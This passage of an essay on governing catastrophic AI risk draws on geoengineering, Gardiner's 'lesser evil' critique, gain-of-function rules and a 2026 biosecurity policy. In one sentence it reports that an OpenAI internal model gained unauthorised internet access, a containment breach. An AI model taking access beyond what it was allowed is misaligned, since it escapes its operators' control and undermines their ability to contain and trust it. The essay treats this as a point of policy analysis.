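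Solar geoengineering would cool the Earth by putting particles into the upper atmosphere to block some sunlight. Baum explains how it could cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one. The particles last only a few years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic interrupted this work, the warming held back until then would arrive quickly, in a world already weakened by the first disaster. Baum thinks that if civilisation could survive ordinary warming but not this double catastrophe, it may be best to endure the warming, however painful. A world that came to depend on AI to prevent plagues could face a similar shock if the AI stopped working.

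Even harmless steps towards geoengineering have met resistance. In 2021, Harvard researchers planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in the region, objected to the project and to the lack of consultation, and the flight never took place. The flight would have endangered hardly anyone, and the objections were mainly about who was deciding and where the research might lead.

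Supporters of geoengineering research often argue that governments will probably fail to cut emissions. They say a later generation may then have to choose between climate catastrophe and geoengineering, so people should prepare the lesser evil now. Gardiner, in *Is "Arming the Future" with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?* (2010), replies that this argument leaves out how the emergency would arise. In his view, it would result from people's continuing failure to do what they already know they should, rather than from bad luck. Calling geoengineering the lesser evil directs attention to the final choice and away from those who made it necessary. They might also owe the victims much more than the means to cool the planet, such as help in adapting and compensation if the cooling went wrong.

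Gardiner's criticism was about the climate, but it can fit AI developers too. In June 2026, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. The letter warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept people from obtaining biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). Altman's and Amodei's companies build some of the models that could do this. If they later defended a dangerous launch as a lesser evil than AI-designed plagues, they would be leaving out their own part in the emergency. The same would be true of a company that justified an early launch by pointing to a race it had helped to speed up.

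The criticism doesn't fit every case. AI companies didn't create asteroids or nuclear weapons. Warning people about a danger and asking for a law against it is also the opposite of hiding how the danger arises.

Even where the criticism fits, it doesn't show that the launch would be wrong. If a man leaves his gas on and the fumes endanger a neighbour, he should break down her door to rescue her, but he shouldn't expect praise, and he owes her a new door. Similarly, a developer who helped cause an emergency might be right to launch a protective AI, but would still have to answer for the emergency. It would have been better to prevent the emergency, which is a reason to support DNA screening and a slower AI race now.

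### What the precedents share with AI, and what they lack

In all these cases, a few people could endanger many who had no say, and nobody could measure both the risk and the protection well. The gain-of-function rules are the most useful model for AI because they turned the moral questions into tests that a project could fail. A government adopted them, which doesn't prove they are right but does show that requiring more than a favourable balance of benefits over risks is a workable policy.

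An immediate launch of superintelligence would struggle to meet several of the 2017 criteria. It could fail because waiting would be safer, as it could under the rules for research on children. Reviewers would also ask whether the company had shown that it could contain its systems, which would be hard for OpenAI to show after its internal model gained unauthorised internet access. In a satirical post, *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), the virologist Angela Rasmussen contrasts AI development with virology, where researchers have to obey rules at several levels and "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". The record of laboratory accidents suggests that these rules don't always work.

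AI differs from flu research in both its potential harm and its potential benefit. The inputs in Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case imply about 1.6 billion deaths, which would leave most people alive. An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so the standard for AI should be at least as strict. But a ferret experiment produces only knowledge, which other people then have to turn into vaccines. A superintelligence might make the vaccines itself, so it could offer much more protection in return for its risk.

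Stopping AI would also be harder, because AI companies have their own money and compete with rivals. The US government could pause flu experiments because it was funding them, and continuing the work would not have given rival researchers a decisive military advantage.

The 2026 policy still treats the two fields very differently. A laboratory that wants federal money to modify a dangerous virus may have to pass an independent review first. The policy doesn't forbid purely computational research, even to design new pathogens, unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. For AI in biology, it only requires the White House science office to set up a group to monitor progress.
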